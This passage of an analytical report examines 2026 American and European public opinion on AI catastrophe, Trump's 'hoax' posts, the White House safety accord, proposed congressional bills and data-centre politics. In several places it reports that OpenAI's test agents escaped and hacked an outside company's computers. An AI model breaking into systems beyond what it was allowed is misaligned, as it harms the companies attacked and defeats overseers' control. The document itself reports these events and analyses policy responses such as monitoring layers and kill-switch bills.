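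Organisations' actions may be more persuasive than any statement. Moving a large company's systems to new encryption is slow and expensive, so firms are unlikely to bring the work forward by years just for publicity. People who doubt that a warning is sincere can look at this spending, although few of them will hear about a migration schedule.

### From hacking to catastrophe

In these examples, most news reports on both episodes focused on software, banks and encryption. AInauten's *Anthropic just made AI scarier* (2026), a reposted article about Mythos, has a headline that could suit a story about extinction, but it opens by explaining a security problem. The "doomsday" in the *Wall Street Journal* also referred to something narrower, a threat to Bitcoin.

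Commentators and politicians were more willing to connect hacking with loss of control. *How scary is Claude Mythos* describes how the model could break into fully updated computers, then promises to explain how Anthropic plans "to save us from their creation". Mowshowitz treats the cryptography findings as a lesson that AI will develop abilities nobody expected. Burnham warned on 30 November of significant harm if AI became able to escape human control. When reporters asked him about encryption three days later, he said again that humans must stay in control of the technology. CNA's encryption story includes his earlier warning.

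The American agencies discussed only cybersecurity, but their joint statement credited the discoveries to "super intelligence" models. Trump had told federal bodies in September to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", as ITWeb explains. British campaigners use it for AI far beyond human ability, so a reader who didn't know about the change could have thought officials were announcing that such AI had arrived.

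The YouGov and Quinnipiac polls can't show whether either episode changed beliefs about catastrophe. YouGov finished its spring poll on extinction five days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so asking the same question a few weeks later would have made a good comparison. YouGov's September figures come too late for that, because by then OpenAI's test agents had escaped and hacked another company. Quinnipiac's steady figures from March and September are about daily life, not catastrophe.

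The ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of October 2026 can serve as a baseline for measuring public reaction to the cryptography warning, because it had separate questions on hacking and extinction. If only the hacking figure had risen in a later poll, people would have taken the warning as narrowly as officials worded it. A rise in both would suggest that news about code-breaking also makes loss of control seem more plausible. The later poll would have had to take place before about 9 December, though, if the effect faded as quickly as that of the American terrorism alerts.

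## The US president's denial of AI danger in September 2026

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, American and British officials took the company's warnings about hacking seriously. In September, the heads of three AI companies asked for a slowdown, and President Trump told the public the danger was a hoax. If people's fear of an AI catastrophe depends on what their leaders say, such a blunt denial should have calmed at least some of his supporters.

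### From a resignation to an accord

In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into an outside company's computers. Alarm grew in the second week of September, when a researcher quit Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". According to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), the researcher also said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone.

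His message went viral. On Saturday 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. He wrote that AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and he cited the attack by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company also builds advanced models, backed him the same weekend. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* reports that Altman also put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public until 2027 because of safety concerns.

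Trump replied on Monday 14 September with a series of social media posts. He wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX", and that the only guardrail it needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. That day he also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's live interview at a technology conference. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over", as Basu (2026) recounts in *I am the Hoax Buster*.

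On 19 September Trump announced that he intended to create an "AI Force", according to Irtafax (2026). On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Trump denied that people would lose control of AI, but he still treated it as a matter of national security. On 14 September he wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He saw the threat as China winning with AI, rather than the technology itself.

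It is less clear how much he meant to deny. His phrase "all other things bad" would also cover hacking and job losses. But in the same posts he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, so he must have thought there was something to stop. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said the president was only dismissing as a hoax the idea that everyone would be dead in ten years.

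### What the companies promised

The accord calls for companies that train and release the most capable models to set up four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). First, each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, watch for risks involving hacking, biology and chemistry, and make sure its models don't break into other systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an outside auditor assesses the same controls. Fourth, independent board members oversee the whole arrangement.

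The signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text creates no legal duties for now, but it allows that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

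Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". He had asked for slower development two weeks earlier, and none of the four layers would slow it. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied and said that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

Self-policing works only if executives act on what their staff tell them. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor or an independent board committee might catch a failure like that, but the accord gives the government no new power to act if one does.

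The promise about unintended hacking is also hard to reconcile with the posts of 14 September. A model that breaks into another company's computers without being asked has escaped its makers' control, if only briefly. The president had therefore signed a safeguard against a small version of the danger he called a hoax. The two positions could be consistent if he believed that models misbehave but that companies can fix them long before anything worse happens. Still, anyone who relied on him for guidance heard in mid-September that there was nothing to fear, and at the end of the month that the companies needed four layers of control.

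### The administration's case

Trump's main argument was the familiar one that a slowdown would give China the lead. Johnson had made the same point the day before the posts, when he ruled out a moratorium but said the models had to be safe. Altman partly conceded the point. He wrote that competition did not justify recklessness, but that the companies would need the government's help with international coordination.

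Hillary Clinton, the former secretary of state, drew the opposite conclusion from the rivalry with China. China's president was due at the White House two weeks later, and she wanted the government to have a plan for enlisting the Chinese. On the day of Trump's posts, China's spy chief warned that AI could endanger the Communist Party's hold on power. But the foreign ministry complained of American "fearmongering", so Beijing was not publicly offering to slow down either.

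The administration also doubted the companies' motives. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Sacks answered that the companies wanted a government approval process to replace their liability for the enormous damages they would owe if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. He also accused them of wanting an exemption from competition law so that they could form a cartel. He wrote that they could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frightened them.

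Sacks is right that a company can hold back its own model, but a company that does so alone loses ground to its competitors, which is why Amodei asked for cooperation. Trump's and Sacks's suspicions also conflict, because Trump thought regulation would ruin the companies and Sacks thought they would profit from it. A company's warning can be true even if its reasons for giving it are selfish, and Sacks himself assumes in his argument about damages that AI could cause a damaging attack.

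Trump's last argument was that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. This argument has some merit. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) notes that the government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and that Trump had signed an order on AI in June. But prosecutions and lawsuits mostly come after the harm, when it would be too late to deal with a catastrophe, and a strong president is a safeguard only until the next election.

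Some people outside the administration thought the fear would pass. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, called it a typical technology panic, with few bad effects today and a lot of dread about the future. He expected people to relax as they gained experience with AI, and cited a poll in which at least a third of people in five of six countries had rarely or never used it. But in April 2023, Americans who often used AI tools were much more worried about extinction than those who never did, so experience may not calm people as much as he expected.

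### Republicans who disagreed

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously (Raw Story, *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk*, 2026). Senator Thom Tillis said that anyone telling the president the danger was a hoax should look at what Anthropic and other leading companies had seen. Senator John Kennedy spoke of a "Terminator risk", in which AI becomes something like an independent species that no longer works for people. Representatives Ralph Norman and Jeff Van Drew, who usually stay close to Trump, also disagreed with him on the record. Senator Kevin Cramer, speaking more about voters than about AI, called the president's stance "the least popular position in America".

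Democrats objected more strongly. Barack Obama and Clinton had already urged their party to treat AI as an acute national security crisis. The day after Trump's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders called the president's ignorance of the subject "truly embarrassing" at a Washington forum. The other main speaker was Steve Bannon, a far-right former Trump adviser. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes the event. Sanders complained that a few very rich people were making nearly all the decisions about AI, and that Congress had done nothing about it under either party.

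These disagreements make September a poor test of what happens when a party agrees in public. A Republican who followed the news closely could hear the president deny the danger and Tillis, Kennedy and Bannon take it seriously. But most people follow a president far more closely than a senator, and Trump did much to associate AI fears with Democrats. He accused them of stoking the panic, and Basu notes that he listed it with the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments. His supporters had heard him call each of those a hoax, so they could tell which side he wanted them to take without knowing anything about AI.

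### Did Trump's voters follow him?

Public First, a London research firm, happened to be polling for Politico when the posts appeared. It surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. The breakdown by vote in the 2024 election, when Trump ran against Kamala Harris, comes from The Blaze, and the totals in the last row come from The Express Tribune.

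| Risk that AI will destroy humanity | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% |
| Significant | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate | 27% | 29% |
| At least moderate | 60% | 70% |

(The three answers for Harris voters add up to 72%, which is a little more than rounding should allow, so one of the figures may be slightly wrong.)

Six in ten of Trump's voters saw a real risk of something he was calling a hoax. If the sample contained about 650 voters in each group, the ten-point gap between the groups has a margin of error of about five points, so it is probably real, but it is small by the standards of American politics.

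Some of these people answered before Trump had posted anything, which makes the poll hard to interpret. But Public First could compare people who answered on 13 September with people who answered on 15 September, as Davis and Silver did with the terrorism alerts. If a third of the interviews took place each day, the comparison would include about 220 Trump voters from before the posts and 220 from after. The margin of error on the difference would be about nine points, too large to detect a drop from 60% to 55%.

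In the same poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity believe what they say, while 26% said the warnings were marketing. Landymore concludes that the public mostly believes what the leaders say, but people can think Amodei is sincere without thinking he is right. Landymore's headline about "terrified" Americans also overstates the results, because 26% of the sample chose "moderate" and the poll included no question about terror.

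YouGov polled Americans for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September, after the posts, and found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Comparing the two polls could give the impression that Republican fear fell by half within a week, from 60% to 29%, and that the gap between the parties more than doubled.

The two polls don't show that Republicans changed their minds, because the pollsters asked about different things. Public First asked about the destruction of humanity, while "the risks of AI" also include lost jobs and fake videos. Dana, the bus driver who puts the odds of catastrophe at 3%, might call the risks very serious and still say that the risk of destruction is very low. The 60% also combines three answers, down to "moderate", while the 29% counts only people who chose "very serious". A Republican who saw a moderate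 danger on 13 September could give a milder answer on 18 September without having changed his mind. The groups also differ slightly, since not everyone who voted for Trump identifies as a Republican, and vice versa.

### The same question before and after

To see whether the posts changed anyone's beliefs, researchers need polls that asked the same question before and after 14 September and split the answers by party. The closest published polls are YouGov's from May and July, which asked whether AI was advancing too fast, and an AP and NORC poll published on 8 October, which asked a very similar question and is reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

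| AI is moving too fast | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov (2026), 9 to 11 May | 71% | 77% | 68% |
| YouGov, July | 63% | 68% | 56% |
| AP and NORC, October | 64% | about 75% | about 50% |

The fall from May to July probably doesn't reflect a change in opinion. The answers add up to 100% in May but only 89% in July, so about one person in nine in July must have been unsure or given no answer. Among those who chose an answer in July, 71% (63 out of 89) said AI was moving too fast, the same share as in May.

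Almost everyone gave an answer in the October poll, so it is easier to compare with the May poll. Democrats' answers hardly changed between May and October. The Republican figure fell from 68% to about half, and the gap between the parties grew from nine points to about 25. Cue theory predicts this pattern if a president's supporters listen to him and his opponents already disagreed. A difference between the pollsters could also produce a drop, but only if it affected Republicans and not Democrats.

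Even so, the posts may not have caused the change. Some of the decline may have come before September, since 63% of Republicans with an opinion said in July that AI was moving too fast, assuming Republicans were unsure about as often as everyone else. Throughout the period, an election campaign was under way and Trump was promoting AI. By October he had also signed the accord, which could have reassured Republicans who thought the companies needed controls. In the AP and NORC poll, 8% of people said AI was moving too slowly, against 2% in YouGov's May poll, which suggests that the two polls differ for reasons unrelated to the president.

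There is less evidence about catastrophe itself. In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of October, 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH. A month earlier, 34% of Trump voters and 43% of Harris voters had told Public First that the risk was at least significant. Here too the Republican figure is clearly lower in the later poll and the Democratic figure is about the same. But the two polls described the risk differently and used different panels of respondents, so the comparison is only weak evidence of a fall among Republicans.

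In YouGov's polling, however, conservatives were as concerned about AI ending the human race in September 2026 as in 2023. Their concern should have dropped if Trump's promotion of AI over the preceding year and a half had made his supporters much less afraid of extinction.

The evidence is consistent with Trump's denial having a modest effect on Republicans' views of how fast AI should develop and little or none on their fear of extinction. In the experiment on warnings about China, official messages similarly changed what people wanted done more than how threatened they felt. Trump's argument was also mostly about speed, as he rejected a slowdown on the grounds that China would catch up.

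Most Americans may have given little weight to the president's denial. In the AP and NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. Some may have disapproved because of the posts, but people who already distrusted him had no reason to find his denial reassuring.

### Six countries

Public First also polled more than 2,000 people in each of Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain for Politico, using the same questions on the same three days. If a president's denial makes a country calmer, Americans should have been among the least afraid.

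| Answer | United States | Range across the six countries |
|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% | 55% to 65% |
| Very low risk or none | 22% | 22% to 33% |
| Pause development | 48% | 45% to 51% |
| Continue development | 31% | 31% to 40% |

Americans were among the most worried on most of these questions. No other country had a smaller share who saw little or no risk, or a smaller share who wanted development to continue. Americans were also more likely to expect the worst, with 17% answering "almost certainly". Irtafax gives an average of 12% across the six countries, so the other five must have averaged about 11%.

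Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* describes these results as a panic spreading from Silicon Valley to the rest of the West. It also says a majority of adults wanted to suspend development, although its own figures show a majority only in Britain, at 51%. Elsewhere, a pause was more popular than the alternative.

European leaders spoke very differently from Trump. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, supported the calls for caution in her annual speech that week. She said that if the people developing the technology were clear about the danger, Europe should be too. She invited the leading AI companies to talks on how the EU could help the industry manage the pace of progress. However, the EU had also spent most of the previous year trying to catch up in AI.

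Similar levels of fear under such different leaders suggest that much of the fear came from other sources. The warnings from Amodei and the former Anthropic researcher spread between countries within hours, and films about killer robots also reach international audiences. In all six countries, people were more inclined to believe the industry's warnings were sincere than to dismiss them as marketing. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after the same warnings, describes growing worry in a country whose government was not denying the danger.

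But the comparison can't show that Trump's denial had no effect. Public First finished its interviews the day after his posts, when many Americans had not yet heard about them. Without the denial, American fear might have been even higher, because the companies and the hacking incidents were close to home. The posts could also have calmed some Republicans and alarmed some Democrats, leaving the national figure unchanged. Public fear may even have prompted the denial, since a politician has little reason to denounce a fear that hardly anyone shares.

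Comparing countries also assumes that people understood the question in the same way. "Moderate" may sound milder in one language than in another, so a difference of a few points between, say, Germany and Britain could come from the translation. People who give similar answers about risk may also want different things from their governments.

Views of AI differed more by party in the United States than in Europe and Canada, where wariness was mostly shared across parties. Trump voters were almost evenly split on pausing AI development, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing, while Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%. Trump voters were also more likely than Harris voters to call the industry's warnings marketing.

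The countries also differed on competition. In Canada and Britain, 53% were willing to let their country fall behind others in AI for the sake of safety. Almost half of Trump voters said the United States must not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Many of them may have believed this before Trump did, although he had been telling them so for years.

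## How public concern acts on governments

By the time Trump called the danger a hoax, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In early December Congress had still not agreed on a law. Public concern changes policy only if people care about the issue more than about most others and want something fairly specific, and if politicians expect to lose votes by refusing it or gain votes by delivering it.

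In the June 2026 poll that Jain presents, a quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. When voters give an issue such low priority, politicians are freer to follow companies, donors and their own officials.

Voters may also agree that something must be done but disagree about who should do it, which makes it hard for any single law to satisfy them all. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to AI. But 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

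Voters may not know which party to support on AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, about 4 in 10 Americans in the autumn 2026 AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on the issue. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it.

Politicians may take an interest in AI without passing laws. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" for senators, technology executives and others. The resulting report mostly recommended more funding for AI, and bills on deceptive election material and high-risk AI stalled. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that the secrecy helped stall the bills because the press and the public learned too little to push for them. They had objected to the closed meetings at the time, so they are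 partly defending an old position. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from the negotiations.

### Does Congress follow the public?

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) is the most direct study of whether politicians follow the public on AI. It covers 2017 to 2019 and uses 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keyword lists to identify which of these discussed innovation, ethics or competition with other countries, then compared the weekly totals using models that allow for trends over time.

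The table shows how much more Congress tweeted in weeks when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher. (A standard deviation measures how much a number typically varies.)

| Subject | Tweets from Congress in an average week | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

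In the other direction, a similar rise in tweets from Congress was associated with only 2.4% more tweets from the public. Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress in discussing AI, but only for AI overall and for innovation.

The contrast between 22.4% and 2.4% is weaker evidence than it looks. Both figures describe what happened within the same week, so they can't show who moved first. In a simple regression, each percentage would equal

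correlation × standard deviation of the responding group's tweets ÷ their average

and the correlation is the same in both directions. Congress sent about seven tweets a week, and chance alone would make a number that small vary by about 39% of its average. The public's 31,000 weekly tweets were probably much steadier in proportion. Schiff's models are more complex than a simple regression, but much of the contrast could still come from this difference. The p-values for the two directions, 0.003 and 0.002, are also almost identical.

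Schiff's second analysis is more convincing because it tests whether one group's tweets predict another's in later weeks. Public tweets explained about 9 to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, but Congress had no such influence on the public. An outside event could still produce this pattern if the public reacted to it within days and Congress a week later.

On ethics, Schiff found no clear influence in either direction. The estimate of 13.1% is not much smaller than the one for innovation, but two tweets a week are too few to distinguish a modest effect from chance. Over the three years, ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, while its share of the public's rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%, so members of Congress must have taken up the subject mostly for other reasons.

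Schiff recognises that people who tweeted with #AI in 2018 were probably more enthusiastic about the technology than most voters. He measured attention rather than laws, and did not study catastrophic risk separately. His results give some reason to expect members of Congress to talk about AI when the public does, but little reason to expect them to share the public's particular fears.

### What voters ask for

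In an AP and NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast. People ranked human control of AI and protecting workers about equally, both well above competing with China. They ranked promoting innovation only slightly above competing with China.

Most Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly well before the warnings of September. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a figure of 63% in February. The two polls are not quite comparable, because 16% told Pew they were not sure, but the autumn's events do not seem to have created the majority.

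Most Americans also thought their government did not take the risks of AI seriously enough. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of October 2026, 57% said this of the administration and 54% said it of Congress. Republicans controlled both, so dissatisfied voters could hold one party responsible.

### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The measure was part of Trump's tax and spending bill, and states that passed AI laws would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure. Hours before passing the bill, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

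The senators voted as most of the public would have wanted. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58% of Americans polled that April, including 54% of Republicans, wanted strict regulation of AI. But Eichen and colleagues do not say that public opinion caused the vote. Seventeen Republican governors and many state legislators and attorneys general opposed the measure. They stood to lose power, and senators had reason to listen to them even if no voter had heard of the proposal.

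After the vote, Republicans tried a second time to block state AI laws, using a defence bill, but abandoned the attempt. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* describes a $150 million lobbying fight over the issue, in which donors worried about AI safety funded one side. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

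### The bills of 2026

By mid-September 2026, members of both parties had proposed several laws on dangerous AI. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describe the main ones.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require safety plans and outside audits, let the commerce secretary suspend development in an emergency, and override state laws on AI development for three years |
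| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Make companies keep the ability to shut down their advanced systems |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Have the standards agency NIST develop ways to find and control AI agents |
| Testing bill | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers, including loss of control |
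| Superintelligence ban | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Permanently ban superintelligence |

Senate leaders were also working on their own bill. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reports that the negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and that their draft would override state laws.

Several of these proposals address loss of control, so the subject had reached Congress. But "catastrophic" can cover much smaller disasters in a bill than in a poll about extinction. According to Broadband Breakfast, the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or more than $1 billion in property losses.

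None of the bills came close to passing that autumn. Eleven bills from the package Obernolte and Trahan drafted cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The day after Trump's posts, Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch.

The Obernolte-Trahan package lost support from some of the people who most wanted safety rules because it planned to override state laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft. By 4 December, members of Congress had not agreed on which ideas to include in a law, or whether it should override state laws, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst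 harms* (2026). Trump could also veto any bill they passed.

### AI in the midterms

In November, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says voters were answering about "AI and data centers". In either case, a voter could answer "crucial" out of anger about a noisy data centre nearby, without fearing AI, so the poll doesn't show how many voters were worried about AI itself.

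Voters approved 40 of 41 local measures against data centres or related projects. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports that in an August survey of 1,000 Americans, before the vote, 65% opposed having a data centre in their community. Asked to explain, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% a broad distrust of AI and its makers, and 10% utility bills.

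Opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. The researchers suggest that Republicans may have lost votes because of their ties to an unpopular industry. But people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have adopted their candidate's view of data centres.

Opposition to data centres did not decide everyone's vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed having a new one nearby but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. These voters' concern had become a clear demand, but it lost their party few votes.

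Politicians responded before the election. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had predicted that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, who called this a pause "in name only", won the election.

### Extinction, jobs or electricity bills

A year before the midterms, Trippenbach and colleagues argued that warnings of extinction would not mobilise the public, but that worries about jobs and children could. They think the catastrophic risks are real and want laws against them, and they propose using everyday worries to create "policy demand".

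Their evidence includes the message test, run in October 2025, in which existential risk came last. The researchers wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 messages on six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four random messages.

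Jobs scored highest, followed by children. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The test shows only which messages people preferred when they had to choose between them, and nobody in the study actually signed a petition. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

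The researchers also found that few people searched for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 letters and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots.

The politics of 2026 support the broad idea that concrete problems mobilise people, and the problem that mobilised them most was the cost of electricity. In a Politico poll reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. Support for a local data centre was 37%, but fell to 12% if it would raise people's energy bills by $50 a month.

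Suppose a data centre opens near Dana, a bus driver, and her electricity bill goes up by $50 a month. AI now matters to her almost as much as rent, and she votes for a candidate who promises to stop new data centres. She still puts the odds of an AI catastrophe at 3%. A campaigner who sees only her vote might conclude that she wants a law against superintelligence.

The plan to use everyday worries about AI to win laws against catastrophe has a weakness, because politicians can address those worries and stop there. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for AI laws to protect children, stop electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. Congress could do all of this without making loss of control any less likely.

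Warnings of extinction may also influence politicians without mobilising many voters, because politicians can find a warning convincing themselves or want to be ready if voters come to believe it. The proposed ban on superintelligence was a response to the fear of losing control of AI, not to electricity bills. In late November, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped both parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

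### Voters, companies and events

Some of the 2026 bills had causes other than public pressure. When Gottheimer and Lawler announced their bill, they cited the hack of another company by OpenAI's agents. The hack can't have prompted Obernolte and Trahan's draft, which they published on 4 June, before OpenAI disclosed it. MeriTalk's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* describes a letter in which Senator Ben Ray Luján also gave recent incidents as a reason to act. Politicians may prefer to cite a hack even when they are responding to polls.

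Officials follow the same news as everyone else, and their views can change along with the public's. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected local officials in spring 2022 and about 500 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. Most of these officials did not expect to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so pressure from voters is unlikely to explain much of the change.

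AI companies and their executives funded both sides of the debate over AI rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that favours looser rules, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action (not the London polling firm), which wants more oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. A candidate who supports AI safety may therefore be responding to voters, to a company or to both.

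Money seems to have mattered most when few voters were paying attention. A committee funded mainly by Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York politician who had backed AI regulation, and he lost his primary. The two largest AI political networks spent $50.7 million on primaries but then nearly stopped spending. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept which found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. The Intercept attributes the drop to public hostility towards data centres and AI.

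Another explanation, reported in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, is that Leading the Future concentrated on primaries because it thought its money worked better there. But its advertising suggests it knew AI was hard to sell to voters. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes an early advertisement for a Texas Republican that mentioned American technology and beating China but never mentioned AI directly.

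Companies can also influence what a law contains when voters force politicians to pass one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds that the strictest state bills on advanced AI failed, while more modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. Lobbying could explain this, but so could legislators' reluctance to require something nobody had tried.

The clearest signs of public pressure are cases like Abbott's, where a politician, just before an election, drops a policy he has been promoting. On AI safety, the evidence is mostly politicians' promises. IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, pledged to pursue basic AI safety legislation in his first 100 days as majority leader. He was seeking other senators' votes, but one of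 them, John Hickenlooper, had told both candidates that Democrats had a "two-year audition" before the next presidential election, with AI safety as one of three priorities.

### Does government action calm people?

A new law or safety institute could reassure people that somebody is dealing with the danger. It could also convince them that the danger is real, since governments don't usually act against imaginary threats. A person may have both reactions, becoming more certain that AI is dangerous but less afraid that it will do harm.

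No study described here directly tests how public concern about AI affects governments. Research on public spending offers a partial parallel. Trippenbach and colleagues cite 1995 work by the political scientist Christopher Wlezien, who compared the public to a thermostat. When the American government spent more on something, people tended to want less additional spending on it. If the same holds for AI, a strong law would reduce demand for more laws. But people can stop asking for new rules and still believe that a catastrophe is likely.

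Reassurance also depends on people believing that the government can handle AI. In a poll reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a similar share to 2023. In between, Biden issued his order on AI and Trump revoked it, but neither action seems to have changed many voters' views.

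The White House accord does not appear to have satisfied most people. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken after the companies had signed it, 57% said the administration took AI risks too lightly, though the figure might have been higher without the accord. Worry about AI has also kept growing in Britain, which has tested advanced models through a public institute since 2023, but the models have become more capable too.

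Abbott's freeze on permits gave Texan opponents of data centres much of what they wanted, but the dispute continued. The campaign group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits, which helped Hinojosa argue that the freeze wasn't real. She promised a moratorium of her own.
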